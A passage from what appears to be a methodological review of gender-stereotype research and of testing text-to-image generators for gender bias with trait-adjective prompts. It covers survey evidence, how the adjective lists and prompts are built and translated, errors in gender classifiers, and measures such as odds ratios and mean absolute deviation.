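Politeness alone probably does not explain the rise in "equal" answers, because it should have made them more common for every kind of trait, and they increased significantly only for competence. People remained willing to tell pollsters that women are more emotional and men more aggressive. Eagly and colleagues also found no sign that respondents had become keener to credit women with likeable traits. For communion, respondents linked the less likeable words to women more strongly. The polls did not include implicit measures, which infer associations from reaction times, so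 people may still associate men with competence in a way they would reject if asked.

Agreement across groups was high. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that in 2018, among people who saw a difference between the sexes on a given trait, 92% of men and 95% of women considered women more communal, and 24% of men and 31% of women considered women more agentic. Each sex was somewhat more likely than the other to rate its own sex as more competent, but 70% of the men who saw a difference in competence still chose women.

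These percentages measure how many people believe in a difference, not how large they think it is. A poll could find that 97% choose women even if everyone believed that women were only very slightly warmer. So 97% should not be treated as the share of women that a generator ought to produce for "a warm person", or as the share that would accurately copy the stereotype. The polls give a direction to compare with the direction of the shift. They are more definite only where most people answer "equal", which suggests that the adjective should hardly change the share of women.

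### The same questions in 40 countries

Christa Nater, David Miller, Eagly and Sabine Sczesny have since extended this work beyond the United States. They used a 1995 Gallup poll of 22 nations and repeated it in 40 nations in 2023, with more than 25,000 respondents in total. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* reports that in every nation, most respondents considered men more agentic and women more communal, and in most nations they considered the sexes equal in qualities such as intelligence and creativity. The male skew for "competent" therefore differs from majority opinion in most of these nations, though possibly not in all.

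### Differences within agency and communion

In *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019) suspected that studies of gender stereotypes disagreed because they measured different parts of agency and communion. They took 74 attributes from earlier research, sorted them by meaning and reduced them to seven short scales. They recruited 628 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to rate men in general, women in general or themselves from 1 to 7.

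The table gives the average rating of women minus the average rating of men, so a negative number means raters saw men as having more of the quality.

| Scale | Example words | Male raters | Female raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental competence | competent, effective | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Leadership competence | achievement-oriented | **−0.44** | −0.08 |
| Assertiveness | dominant, bold | **−0.74** | **−0.44** |
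| Independence | self-reliant | **−0.58** | −0.04 |
| Concern for others | kind, compassionate | **+0.86** | **+0.97** |
| Sociability | communicative, likeable | **+0.76** | **+0.93** |
| Emotional sensitivity | emotional, sentimental | **+0.96** | **+1.63** |

Differences in bold are statistically significant. Assertiveness is the only part of agency that male and female raters both ascribed more to men. Neither group saw a significant difference on the scale that includes the word "competent", which agrees with the polls. On leadership and independence, the stereotype depends on the rater's gender. Female raters' overall agency scores for women and men did not differ significantly, so the overall score hides the gap they saw in assertiveness.

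The convenience sample was large enough to detect the bigger gaps, but the researchers ran many comparisons without strictly correcting for how many they ran. The male raters' result for leadership (p = 0.024) could fairly easily be due to chance, while those for assertiveness and communion are much more reliable. The scales also leave out morality, which together with warmth makes up communion. The polls asked about honesty but averaged it with traits such as "affectionate" and "romantic", so we can say little about whether people link "honest" or "trustworthy" to either gender.

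### How women and men describe themselves

Self-descriptions show how far the stereotypes match the way people see themselves. In *Gender, "Masculinity," and "Femininity"*, a meta-analysis by Hsu, Badura and colleagues (2021), men on average described themselves as more agentic and less communal than women did. Self-ratings in the study by Hentschel and colleagues followed a similar pattern, with exceptions. Women gave themselves lower scores than men did for assertiveness (4.14 against 4.56) and leadership competence (4.45 against 4.92), but nearly the same scores for instrumental competence and independence. Women also rated themselves as less assertive than other women rated women in general. Men rated themselves as far more communal (4.91) than other men rated men in general (4.01).

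PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* describes research by Eagly and Judith Hall in which people's beliefs about how women and men differ matched the direction of the actual difference 85% of the time. People overestimated differences in personality but underestimated differences in areas such as cognitive abilities and choice of occupation.

An estimate of the actual difference between women and men helps to judge how far a generator exaggerates it. The psychologist Stewart-Williams reports an international result in which women scored on average 0.35 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to communion. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, a randomly chosen woman would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen man about 60% of the time, and women would make up about 65% of the most agreeable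 tenth of a population split equally between the sexes. If a generator produced 95% women for "a kind person", the direction would match both the stereotype and the questionnaires, but the proportion would be far above the 65% estimated from questionnaires. That estimate is only a rough guide, because it depends on treating "kind" as "in the top tenth for agreeableness", and because questionnaires record how people see themselves, which may itself reflect the stereotype.

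### The belief that women are less communal in private

The stereotype of women also includes traits that are the opposite of communal, which Martin and Flynn call the uncommunal stereotype. They cite studies in which people describe women, especially successful ones, as conniving, deceitful or manipulative, and analyses of billions of words of text in which "vindictive" and "gossip" are more closely associated with women than with men. They treat this stereotype as a special form of agency because it concerns actions that serve a person's own goals at the expense of others.

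The contradiction may arise because people have different women in mind, such as mothers and feminists, or because some people idealise women while others resent them. Martin and Flynn reply that people sometimes attribute both kinds of traits to the same woman. For example, studies have found that people see attractive women as both warm and devious. They propose that people expect women to be kind in public, where others can punish them for pushing themselves forward, and to pursue their ambitions secretly. Men have less need for secrecy because people accept open ambition from them.

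The evidence that people sometimes call women manipulative is fairly good, but Martin and Flynn only propose the division into public and private behaviour. They present no new data and ask other researchers to test their propositions. Trait prompts would need to include unfavourable adjectives to detect an uncommunal stereotype of women. If people saw women simply as communal, a word for low communion such as "deceitful" should produce more men. If the uncommunal stereotype is strong, the word could produce more women, just as "kind" does.

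### Why people hold these beliefs

The leading explanation is Eagly's social role theory, which holds that people infer women's and men's traits from what they see them doing. Most of what people do is part of a role, such as nurse, parent or manager. An observer who watches a nurse comfort a patient tends to conclude that the nurse is caring, and overlooks that the job requires comforting patients. If most of the nurses an observer sees are women, the observer comes to believe that women are caring. People in the same society form similar beliefs because they see roughly the same division of labour, directly or through the media.

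The theory implies that stereotypes change when roles do, and Eagly and colleagues use it to explain the three trends they found. Women's participation in the US labour force rose from 32% in 1950 to 57% in 2018, and women now earn more degrees than men, so people came to see them as equally competent. Many of the jobs women took were in education, health care and services, which strengthened people's association of women with communion. Women did not gain in perceived agency because men still hold most positions of authority, and because women who enter professions such as medicine and management are concentrated in the more communal branches, such as paediatrics and human resources.

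This account fits the American data well, but so would others, because much else changed in the United States over those 70 years. Comparing countries provides a better test. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports that in the 40-nation study, the belief that women are more communal was stronger where women were more concentrated in jobs such as teaching. Beliefs about competence followed women's share of degrees. But in nations where women had more political power, people saw women as more communal and no more agentic. The researchers suggest this is because women in government tend to run ministries for families rather than finance or defence. That is plausible, but they added this explanation after seeing the result. Those details about women's jobs need an independent test, because the theory can use them to explain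 both a change in stereotypes and the lack of one.

The theory also conflicts with part of the stereotype content model. Under that model, high status makes a group seem competent, so women should still seem less competent than men because they have less income and authority. Eagly and colleagues argue that the prestige of women's occupations, which is now nearly equal to that of men's, influences beliefs about competence more than pay or power does.

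A rival account is that societies credit men with whatever traits they value most. Americans would then see men as independent because they prize independence, while a society that prizes loyalty to the group should see men as more group-minded. Amy Cuddy and colleagues (2015) found this pattern when they compared Americans with South Koreans, and again when they reanalysed Williams and Best's data from 26 nations. *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes* (2024) tested a related idea in 62 nations, asking what men and women should be like. People in more collectivistic nations prescribed relatively more communal traits to men, but individualism did not predict how much agency people prescribed to them. Together with the 40-nation polls, in which women were the more communal gender everywhere, these results suggest that cultural values change the strength of the communal stereotype but do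 not usually reverse it.

Evidence from written language also poses a problem for social role theory. In *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, Napp (2023) measured how closely words for men and women were associated with other words in large collections of text from more than 70 countries. The links between men and careers or science, and between women and family or the arts, were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries, which generally have more equal laws. The conflict with the theory may be smaller than it looks, because developed countries support equal rights but still have labour markets that are highly segregated by gender, as Meeussen, Van Laar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Gender Gap in the Care Economy*. Napp's result also matters for generative models because they learn from text and captions, whose associations may not match survey answers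 from the same society.

Social role theory does not explain why women and men have different roles. Eagly, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, leaves open whether the cause is nature, nurture or both.

### Current beliefs by trait group

| Trait group | Direction of current belief | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, kind, compassionate | Women | Very firm: US polls, 40 nations, male and female respondents |
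| Emotional, sensitive | Women | Firm in the US, with the largest gap in ratings |
| Assertive, aggressive, ambitious | Men | Firm, but with less agreement than for warmth |
| Independent, good at leading | Men, according to men; no difference, according to women | Moderate: one online US sample for the split |
| Competent, intelligent, creative | Equal; Americans who see a difference mostly favour women | Firm for the US and most nations surveyed, but only for stated beliefs |
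| Brilliant, technically gifted | Possibly men | Weak: general questions about intelligence do not cover it |
| Honest, trustworthy | Unclear | Weak: few surveys report it separately |
| Deceitful, manipulative | Possibly women, especially successful ones | Moderate for the link; untested for the public-private explanation |

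## How the adjective lists and prompts are built

Researchers who test image search engines and image generators have taken their trait adjectives mainly from three lists. The first contains words that psychologists rated in five countries, the second contains the opposed pairs of the ABC model, and the third contains masculine and feminine words that psychologists gathered to analyse job advertisements. The lists differ in how favourable their words are and in whether anyone had already linked the words to a gender. Both differences, along with the rest of the prompt's wording, affect how to interpret a shift from the default share of women.

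### Words rated in five countries

Psychologists who studied agency and communion used different trait words across studies, and did not always check whether the agentic words were as favourable or as common as the communal ones. Abele, Uchronski, Suitner and colleagues tried to standardise the choice in *Towards an Operationalization of the Fundamental Dimensions of Agency and Communion* (2008). They collected 304 trait adjectives and used several pretests to reduce them to 69. Then 548 people in Belgium, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States rated these words on agency, communion and valence, with similar results in each country.

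Otterbacher and colleagues used this list for their searches on Bing and described its words as not differing in valence or frequency. That can't be true of the words they used, because their 68 queries include "egoistic", "gullible", "lazy" and "hardhearted" as well as "caring" and "intelligent". The 69 words rated in the original study covered a wide range of valence. Abele, Uchronski and colleagues then used the ratings to propose smaller sets of agentic and communal words that don't differ from each other in valence or frequency. Since 68 is so close to 69, Otterbacher and colleagues almost certainly used the full list but gave it a description that fits only the smaller sets.

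Differences in valence can distort comparisons of agentic with communal words across the long list. People rated the more communal words as more favourable, while agency was unrelated to valence, so a female skew for communal words could reflect their valence alone. Words rated high in agency also tended to be rated low in communion, as "egoistic" plausibly is. If such a word yields mostly men, either its high agency or its low communion could be responsible. Word frequency matters less because it was barely related to either dimension. A tester can avoid most of these problems by using the matched sets or by including the valence ratings in the statistical analysis.

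### The opposed pairs of the ABC model

Fraser and colleagues took their adjectives from Cao and colleagues' 2022 adaptation of the 16 scales that Koch and colleagues had kept for the ABC model. Each scale has a word at either end.

| Dimension | Pairs, from the low end to the high end |
|---|---|
| Agency | powerless–powerful, low-status–high-status, dominated–dominating, poor–wealthy, meek–confident, passive–competitive |
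| Beliefs | religious–science-oriented, conventional–alternative, conservative–liberal, traditional–modern |
| Communion | untrustworthy–trustworthy, dishonest–sincere, unfriendly–friendly, threatening–benevolent, unpleasant–likable, egoistic–altruistic |

Pairs are useful when the default share of women is very high or very low. If the share is already so high that "friendly" can hardly raise it, "unfriendly" can still lower it, and the difference between the two shares would show an association.

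The disadvantage is that most pairs also contrast a positive word with a negative one, such as "sincere" and "dishonest". This contrast is less consistent in the agency pairs, and Fraser and colleagues point out that dominating behaviour counts as high agency but does not necessarily seem good. The pairs were designed for comparing social groups, and some of the words are not personality traits. "Wealthy" and "poor" describe circumstances, and "religious" and "liberal" describe beliefs. A generator can show poverty through clothes and surroundings, much as it can show an occupation through a uniform.

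Fraser and colleagues changed five words of the original model. They replaced "unconfident" and "unassertive" with "meek" and "passive" because the original words each occur less than once per million words in SUBTLEX-US, a collection of American film and television subtitles. A generator's training data may include few captions that contain such rare words. The generator might then produce much the same output for "an unassertive person" as for "a person", and a tester could mistake the effect of a rare word for a lack of bias. But the substitutes change the meaning. "Meek" suggests gentleness and humility as well as a lack of confidence, so the pair "meek–confident" partly tests communion. The other three changes, discussed below, involved ambiguous words.

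### Masculine and feminine words from research on job advertisements

Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, asked whether advertisements hint at the gender of the ideal candidate. They took their gendered words from earlier psychology, including Bem's inventory and published lists of agentic and communal words, and used a program to count them in real advertisements.

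Their list has 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries. Many are stems that match any ending, so "sensitiv-" covers both "sensitive" and "sensitivity". Stems make counting easier but can combine words with different associations. The masculine stem "compet-" matches both "competitive", which belongs to the assertive side of agency, and "competent", which most people in recent surveys link to neither gender. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (2022) calls this work a landmark and discusses it among word lists for agentic and communal traits, but several entries fit neither dimension well, such as "athlet-", "child-" and "masculine" itself.

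Word counts from job advertisements support only the masculine words on the list. In 493 Canadian online advertisements, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs such as plumber and 0.70% for female-dominated jobs such as nurse. Feminine words were about equally common in both. A second sample of 3,640 advertisements for student jobs showed the same pattern. The feminine coding is therefore based only on the older psychological lists.

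Gaucher and colleagues also ran experiments with job advertisements that they wrote in masculine and feminine versions. Students estimated that women held 43% of the jobs in the masculine versions and 49% in the feminine ones, and women found the masculine versions less appealing. The experiments tested whole advertisements full of words that had already been coded, so the results don't show that any single adjective has a gender association. The *Diffusion Bias Explorer*, a public tool for browsing generated images, gets this order backwards when it describes words as gender-coded on the basis of reactions like these.

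*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) used the words in prompts for image generators. The first version of the paper combined 20 adjectives with 150 occupations in prompts such as "Photo portrait of a compassionate CEO". It also included each occupation without an adjective, for a total of 3,150 prompts. Every prompt named an occupation, so none used an adjective alone. The published version dropped the adjectives and tested only occupations.

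Friedrich and colleagues drew on this work for MAGBIG, their benchmark of 3,630 prompts in nine languages. They attached 20 adjectives to "person" instead. Nineteen of these adjectives correspond to entries in the 2011 list.

| Coding in the 2011 list | Adjectives in MAGBIG |
|---|---|
| Masculine | ambitious, assertive, confident, decisive, determined, intellectual, outspoken, self-confident, stubborn |
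| Feminine | committed, compassionate, considerate, emotional, gentle, honest, modest, pleasant, sensitive, supportive |
| Not in the list | unreasonable |

"Confident" and "self-confident" are nearly synonyms, so averaging over the 20 words counts nearly the same association twice. Valence is also uneven. The two most clearly unfavourable words are "stubborn", which is coded masculine, and "unreasonable", while nearly all the feminine words are compliments. The coding of some words, such as "honest" and "intellectual", also goes beyond the survey evidence about people's current beliefs.

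Friedrich and colleagues used three language models to sort the adjectives by stereotype. The models classified ten as male-biased and ten as female-biased. The researchers present this as a sign that the list is balanced, but warn that it should be interpreted cautiously. The warning is sensible because a language model may have learned the same associations as the image generators under test, which makes its classifications weaker evidence than a survey of people would be.

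### Three meanings of "neutral"

A prompt is grammatically neutral if no word in it marks a gender, as in "a sensitive person" rather than "a sensitive woman".

Researchers can also make a comparison neutral by choosing agentic and communal adjectives that are, on average, equally favourable and equally common. Neither valence nor frequency can then easily explain why one set yields more women. Individual words in the matched sets can still differ, and the match depends on who rated the words and which texts the researchers used to measure frequency. For example, a word's frequency in film subtitles may differ considerably from its frequency in picture captions.

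Finally, "neutral" can mean that a word has no association with either gender. A tester can choose words that people regard as ungendered, such as the 20 neutral items in Bem's inventory, but can't guarantee that a model will treat them the same way. The test is supposed to find out whether it does. An adjective can be neutral in grammar, closely matched with others in valence and frequency, and still yield 90% women. That result would be evidence that the model associates the word with women, not that the prompt was badly built.

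The MAGBIG adjectives are grammatically gender-neutral in English, but most of them come from a list of words that psychologists had selected for their gender associations. This is a reasonable way to check whether a model reproduces known stereotypes, but the average bias over these 20 words probably overestimates the bias for adjectives in general. A fairer estimate would require a random sample of trait words, or at least some words with no known gender association for comparison.

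### Asking for a picture of a face

The words around the adjective are meant to produce a realistic picture in which a rater or classifier can recognise a gender. The wording varies between studies.

| Study | Example |
|---|---|
| Otterbacher and colleagues (image search) | "intelligent person" |
| Fraser and colleagues | "portrait of a friendly person" |
| Luccioni and colleagues, first version | "Photo portrait of a compassionate CEO" |
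| Friedrich and colleagues | "a photo of the face of a sensitive person" |
| Weinmann and colleagues | "color portrait photograph of a competent person" |

Without a word like "photo", many results are drawings. In a pilot study for the Bing searches, human raters couldn't determine a gender in 55% of the sketches that the query "person" returned, compared with 7% of the photographs. Otterbacher and colleagues therefore analysed only photographs, which left about 300 of the nearly 1,000 results for a typical trait query.

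"Portrait" makes a visible face more likely, but it can also mean a painting. Fraser and colleagues often got artistic interpretations when they used the word with Midjourney. A setting for more realistic output gave them mostly black-and-white pictures, and adding "color photograph" produced such stylised colours that they could not judge skin colour. They then added "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a popular colour film, and did the same for Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 needed no addition, although they repeated a request when it returned a drawing or a black-and-white picture.

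These changes solved a practical problem but made the systems harder to compare. A difference between DALL-E 2 and Midjourney could come from the models or from the film name, which may have its own associations if photographers use that film more for some subjects than for others. Comparisons within one system are safer, as long as the bare prompt has the same additions.

Luccioni and colleagues tried "Photo of", "Photograph of", "Portrait of" and "Close up of" before choosing "Photo portrait of", which gave the most realistic results. Realism is a good reason to choose a wording, but the other wordings might have produced a different proportion of women. Balestri's results for "someone" and "a human being" suggest that seemingly minor changes in wording can have a large effect. A tester can check by repeating the experiment with several openings and seeing whether adding an adjective shifts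 the proportion of women by about the same amount each time, even if the proportion without an adjective changes.

MAGBIG's occupation prompts provide some evidence that phrasing affects both the picture and the gender balance. Friedrich and colleagues replaced job titles with descriptions such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". On average, the descriptions reduced the measured gender bias. They also produced more pictures of people at work against a detailed background and fewer close portraits. With the model MultiFusion, the median number of attempts needed to get 100 visible faces rose from 109 to 122.

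### Ambiguous adjectives and pictures without people

Fraser and colleagues replaced "warm", "cold" and "repellent" with "friendly", "unfriendly" and "unpleasant" because they found the original words too ambiguous to produce reliable results with an image generator. A prompt for a cold person, for example, could produce somebody who was physically freezing. The new words improved the pictures but narrowed the test of communion, because "friendly" describes sociable behaviour, while psychologists often use "warm" as a name for the whole dimension.

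Otterbacher and colleagues kept "warm" in their searches. Their list also includes "fair", which can refer to justice or to light hair and skin. A page containing "fair person" may be about appearance, so a gender skew in the results would not necessarily be about personality. Testers can find many of these problems by looking at a few pictures for each adjective before the main experiment. They should decide whether to replace a word without looking at its gender counts, or they might unintentionally remove words that contradict their hypothesis.

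Other adjectives are too abstract to produce a person reliably. This was the reason Naik and Nushi left Stable Diffusion out of their analysis of traits. Friedrich and colleagues instead continued generating until they had 100 pictures with a visible face for each prompt. This gives every adjective the same sample size, but the share of women then refers only to pictures with faces:

P(woman | adjective, visible face)

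The share of women among visible faces can differ from their share among all the people the model draws. Suppose a model draws 50 women and 50 men for "a rational person", but shows the faces of 40 of the women and only 20 of the men, with the other men seen from behind at a blackboard. Women would make up 40 of the 60 visible faces, or 67%. Reporting how many pictures were excluded for each adjective, and why, would help readers judge whether this is a serious problem.

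### Translating a trait prompt

English adjectives have the same form whoever they describe. In many other languages, adjectives change to agree with the noun, which has a grammatical gender even if it can refer to anyone. The word for "person" is feminine in German ("Person"), French ("personne"), and Spanish and Italian ("persona"). A German speaker can call a man "eine ehrliche Person" (an honest person), with a feminine article, without implying that he is a woman.

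A model may still have learned that feminine articles and endings often accompany pictures of women. If this effect is the same for every prompt in a language, comparing prompts with and without an adjective removes it, because "eine Person" is feminine in both. But MAGBIG's main score measures the distance from an even gender split, so it includes any effect of the feminine noun.

In French, the bare prompt still carries grammatical gender because "personne" is a feminine noun. After it, "ambitious" becomes "ambitieuse", which differs from the masculine "ambitieux", but "sensible" (sensitive) has the same form in both genders. "Une personne ambitieuse" therefore has one more feminine marker than "une personne sensible". If that marker affects the model's output, "ambitious" will seem more closely associated with women than it would in English, purely because of grammar.

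In MAGBIG's Arabic prompts, the word for "person", "shakhs", is masculine, and so are the adjectives that go with it. Friedrich and colleagues wrongly state that "person" is feminine in all of MAGBIG's languages with gendered nouns. If grammar influences the pictures, it should favour men in the Arabic prompts and women in the German ones, which complicates comparisons between the two languages.

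They translated the prompts by machine in two steps, because they wanted the prompts in each language to differ only in the adjective or occupation:

1. A translation program translated all the English prompts. The researchers then looked for the longest opening that at least a third of the translations shared.
2. They ran the program again and forced it to begin with that opening, so that it could choose only the remaining words.

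A common opening works well in German, where "ein Foto des Gesichts einer" (a photo of the face of a) comes before the adjective. In Chinese, most of the fixed wording comes after the adjective, so a common opening standardizes much less of the sentence. This may be why two of the published Chinese prompts differ in more than the adjective. The prompt for "unreasonable" uses "ren", the ordinary word for a person, while the one for "sensitive" uses "renwu", which is closer to "figure" or "personage". The resulting phrase, "mingan renwu", can easily suggest a politically sensitive figure instead of someone with delicate feelings.

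One native speaker per language reviewed the translations and corrected about 10% of them. Most errors came from ambiguous words. For example, the program translated "groundskeeper" as "Hausmeister", which is closer to "janitor", and the reviewer changed it to "Platzwart". The reviewers were all machine learning experts with experience in machine translation.

Psychologists often use a stricter procedure, back-translation. For the trait questionnaire in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, the 2016 study that divided agency and communion into facets, one native speaker translated the English items and another translated them back. They repeated this until the original and the back-translation had equivalent meanings. Back-translation might well have revealed the problem with "sensitive figure", which a single reviewer can miss while looking at the English original.

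Neither procedure ensures that a translated adjective is as favourable or as common as the original. The five-country study is stronger in this respect because people in each country rated the words. Without such ratings, a difference between a model's results in two languages may come from the translations as well as the model.

### From "sensitive" to a finished prompt

The word "sensitive" shows how a list entry becomes a trait prompt. The finished prompts in the table are from MAGBIG, and the last row gives the bare prompts a tester would need to measure the shift.

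| Step | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the 2011 list | "sensitiv-", coded feminine | – |
| Adjective | sensitive | sensibel |
| Adjective with noun | a sensitive person | eine sensible Person |
| Finished prompt | a photo of the face of a sensitive person | ein Foto des Gesichts einer sensiblen Person |
| Bare prompt | a photo of the face of a person | ein Foto des Gesichts einer Person |

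The translator first has to choose a meaning for "sensitive", which in English can describe somebody who is easily hurt or somebody who notices how others feel. German has "empfindlich" for a person who takes offence easily and "einfühlsam" for one who understands other people's feelings. "Sensibel" keeps more of the English ambiguity, so it is a reasonable choice, but a tester interested in communion might prefer "einfühlsam".

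The German sentence then requires the genitive case, which expresses "of a" and changes "eine sensible" to "einer sensiblen". The article "einer" is feminine, but "sensiblen" would have the same ending with a masculine noun, as in "eines sensiblen Menschen" (of a sensitive human being). The adjective in this template therefore gives the model no information about grammatical gender.

Keeping "Person" in both the trait prompt and the bare prompt is simpler than avoiding its feminine article by switching to the masculine noun "Mensch". The switch would also change the meaning from "person" to "human being", so a change in the share of women could come from either the grammar or the meaning.

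## How the outputs are turned into a bias score

After a tester sends a trait prompt a hundred times, people or a classifier program label the perceived gender in each picture, and a formula turns the labels into a score. Labelling errors can make a gender skew look smaller than it is or create a false one, and the same counts can look like a large effect or none depending on the formula.

### Labels from human raters

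Fraser and colleagues labelled the pictures themselves, with each of the three researchers marking every picture as male, female, gender neutral or without gender information. They converted the labels to numbers and averaged them, so a picture on which they disagreed counted as partly one gender. They left out any picture that at least one of them had marked as without gender information.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

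κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For gender, kappa was 0.92 for DALL-E 2, 0.84 for Midjourney and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion, whose pictures looked less realistic. If two raters each call half the pictures women, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.92 means they agree on 96% of the pictures, and a kappa of 0.75 means they agree on about 88%.

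Kappa is harder to interpret when a generator produces mostly one gender. Two raters who each label 95% of the pictures as men would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47. Raters can also agree because they make the same error. Fraser and colleagues note that all three of them were women in their thirties and forties with degrees from Western universities, which may have influenced their labels.

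### Labels from classifiers

Friedrich and colleagues evaluated 1.8 million pictures for MAGBIG, too many to label by hand, so they used FairFace, a program that estimates gender, race and age from a face. To check it, they had people online label the gender in 250 generated pictures, and FairFace agreed with them on 93.2%. On photographs of real people who had stated their own gender, FairFace was right 97.3% of the time.

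An error rate of about 7% sounds harmless, but it matters most where a generator is most skewed. If a generator draws 100 men and the classifier mislabels 7% of them, the tester records 7% women when the true share is zero. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the general formula, where *p* is the true share of women and *a* is the proportion of each gender that the classifier labels correctly:

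observed share = *p* × *a*(women) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*(men))

With 93% accuracy for both genders, the measured share is 0.07 + 0.86*p*, where *p* is the true share. A true share of 50% is still measured as 50%, but a true share of 100% is measured as 93%, so a true shift of 50 percentage points is measured as 43. Equal error rates therefore make a generator look less biased than it is.

However, error rates are often unequal. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven labelling programs on 6,000 generated pictures that two people had labelled by hand. Thirty of the 100 prompts described a personality, such as "a photo of one real person who is loyal". One of the programs, FairFace, labelled 98.7% of the men correctly but only 88.3% of the women. By the formula, these error rates would make a generator that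 drew women and men equally often appear to draw 45% women.

Other programs did much worse. CLIP-Uncertain, which is meant to set aside pictures of people whose gender is hard to infer, mislabelled 63% of the women among the pictures it kept. With that program, a balanced generator would seem to produce about 80% men. CLIP-Prob, a stricter filter, threw out 81% of the clear pictures and exaggerated one generator's bias score by 27%, enough to change the ranking of the three generators.

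*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used a classifier called DeepFace and found 76.4% men overall. The paper argues that classifier error could produce this figure from a balanced generator only if the error were implausibly large and one-sided. DeepFace would have to label about 53% of the women as men, or roughly 13 people in a balanced sample of 50, but a human reviewer who checked 50 pictures disagreed with it on only two. CLIP-Uncertain shows that errors of the size required do occur, so this small check was worth doing, though it would not be enough to rule out classifier error if the finding were 54% men.

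If testers know the error rates, they can solve the formula for the true share:

*p* = (observed share − (1 − *a*(men))) / (*a*(women) + *a*(men) − 1)

Teo and colleagues tested a correction for classifier error on StyleGAN2, a program that generates faces without a prompt. The share of women among the faces was 64.2% by hand labels, 61.0% by a classifier with about 97% accuracy, and 63.8% after the correction.

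The correction works only if the error rates apply to the pictures being tested. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace correctly classified 99.7% of 1,832 generated faces and DeepFace about 93%, but the prompts specified gender, as in "a group of three Black women". Faces generated from such prompts are probably easier to classify than faces generated from trait prompts. The error rates that Lyu and colleagues found are a better guide because their prompts did not specify gender.

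A classifier's accuracy could also vary with the adjective. If it tended to misclassify smiling men as women, for instance, a "friendly" prompt would seem to produce more women than it did. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested FairFace on 4,000 faces for each of six emotions and found that it correctly classified at least 97% of the men and 97% of the women for every emotion. Facial expression is therefore unlikely to cause a large error, at least with FairFace.

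Lyu and colleagues' raters could not determine a gender in 12.5% of the pictures, because they showed nobody, several people, or someone from behind. The basic version of CLIP, a widely used program that matches pictures with text, gave all of these pictures a gender label anyway. Programs that first looked for a face rejected over 70% of them.

### What two categories leave out

FairFace labels every face "male" or "female", even an androgynous one. A generator that drew ten androgynous people could therefore get the same score as one that drew five obvious women and five obvious men. The label also doesn't record degree, so a face barely classified as female counts as much as one with long hair and heavy make-up.

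The people in the pictures don't exist, so a classifier can't get their gender identity wrong. Wei and colleagues therefore describe their measure as the proportion of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces. Friedrich and colleagues add that current models mostly draw faces that viewers readily classify as a man's or a woman's. Both points make the binary label easier to defend as a description of the output, but the results still leave out non-binary people. Weinmann and colleagues used two categories because they did not think raters could recognise a trans or non-binary person by sight.

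### Four measures of the same counts

The first measure is the share of women, and the second is its shift from the default share. The third is the odds ratio, which is the odds of a man for the trait prompt divided by the odds for the bare prompt. These odds are the number of men divided by the number of women. The fourth is the absolute deviation, which is how far the share of women is from one half in either direction. The table shows these measures for the combined counts that Weinmann and colleagues obtained from three generators.

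| Prompt | Women / men | Share of women | Shift | Odds ratio for a man | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 141 / 51 | 73.4% | – | – | 0.234 |
| "warm person" | 137 / 55 | 71.4% | −2.1 points | 1.11 | 0.214 |
| "competent person" | 45 / 147 | 23.4% | −50.0 points | 9.03 | 0.266 |

The shift is the easiest measure to understand. Its 95% margin of error here is about plus or minus nine points, so "competent" clearly has an effect. For "warm", the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of seven.

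The odds ratio for "competent" is (147/45) / (51/141) = 9.03. Weinmann and colleagues write that a man was 9.03 times more likely to appear, but this figure compares odds, not probabilities. The share of men rose from 26.6% to 76.6%, so a man was 2.88 times as likely to appear. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities as a common mistake in health research. The two ratios are close only when the outcome is rare. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug trial in which 85% of patients survive on the drug and 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

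Odds ratios have two advantages. They have the same size whether the tester counts women or men, while the ratio of shares does not (men became 2.88 times as likely, and women 3.13 times less likely). They also make it easier to compare generators with different default shares. An adjective with an odds ratio of 9.03 would reduce the share of women from 50% to 10% in one generator, but from 95% to 68% in another. The same effect on the odds would therefore shift the share by 40 percentage points in the first generator and 27 in the second.

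The odds ratio fails when a count is zero. Stable Diffusion produced no images of women for "competent person", so its odds ratio is infinite, and Weinmann and colleagues had to abandon a statistical comparison of the platforms. Statisticians often add one half to every count in such cases. With Stable Diffusion's counts, this gives an odds ratio of about 857, but that number depends mainly on the arbitrary choice of one half.

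### When an average hides the effect

With many adjectives, testers usually want a single score for the whole model. Mean absolute deviation averages the absolute deviations over all *k* prompts:

MAD = (|*p*₁ − ½| + |*p*₂ − ½| + … + |*p*ₖ − ½|) / *k*

This measure runs from 0, when every prompt gives equal numbers of women and men, to 0.5, when every prompt gives only one gender. *DALL-Eval* (2022) was an early paper to use it for image generators, and Friedrich and colleagues adopted it for MAGBIG. Lyu and colleagues instead divide the difference between the numbers of men and women by their sum. This gives a score exactly twice as large, so 0.6 in their study corresponds to 0.3 in MAGBIG.

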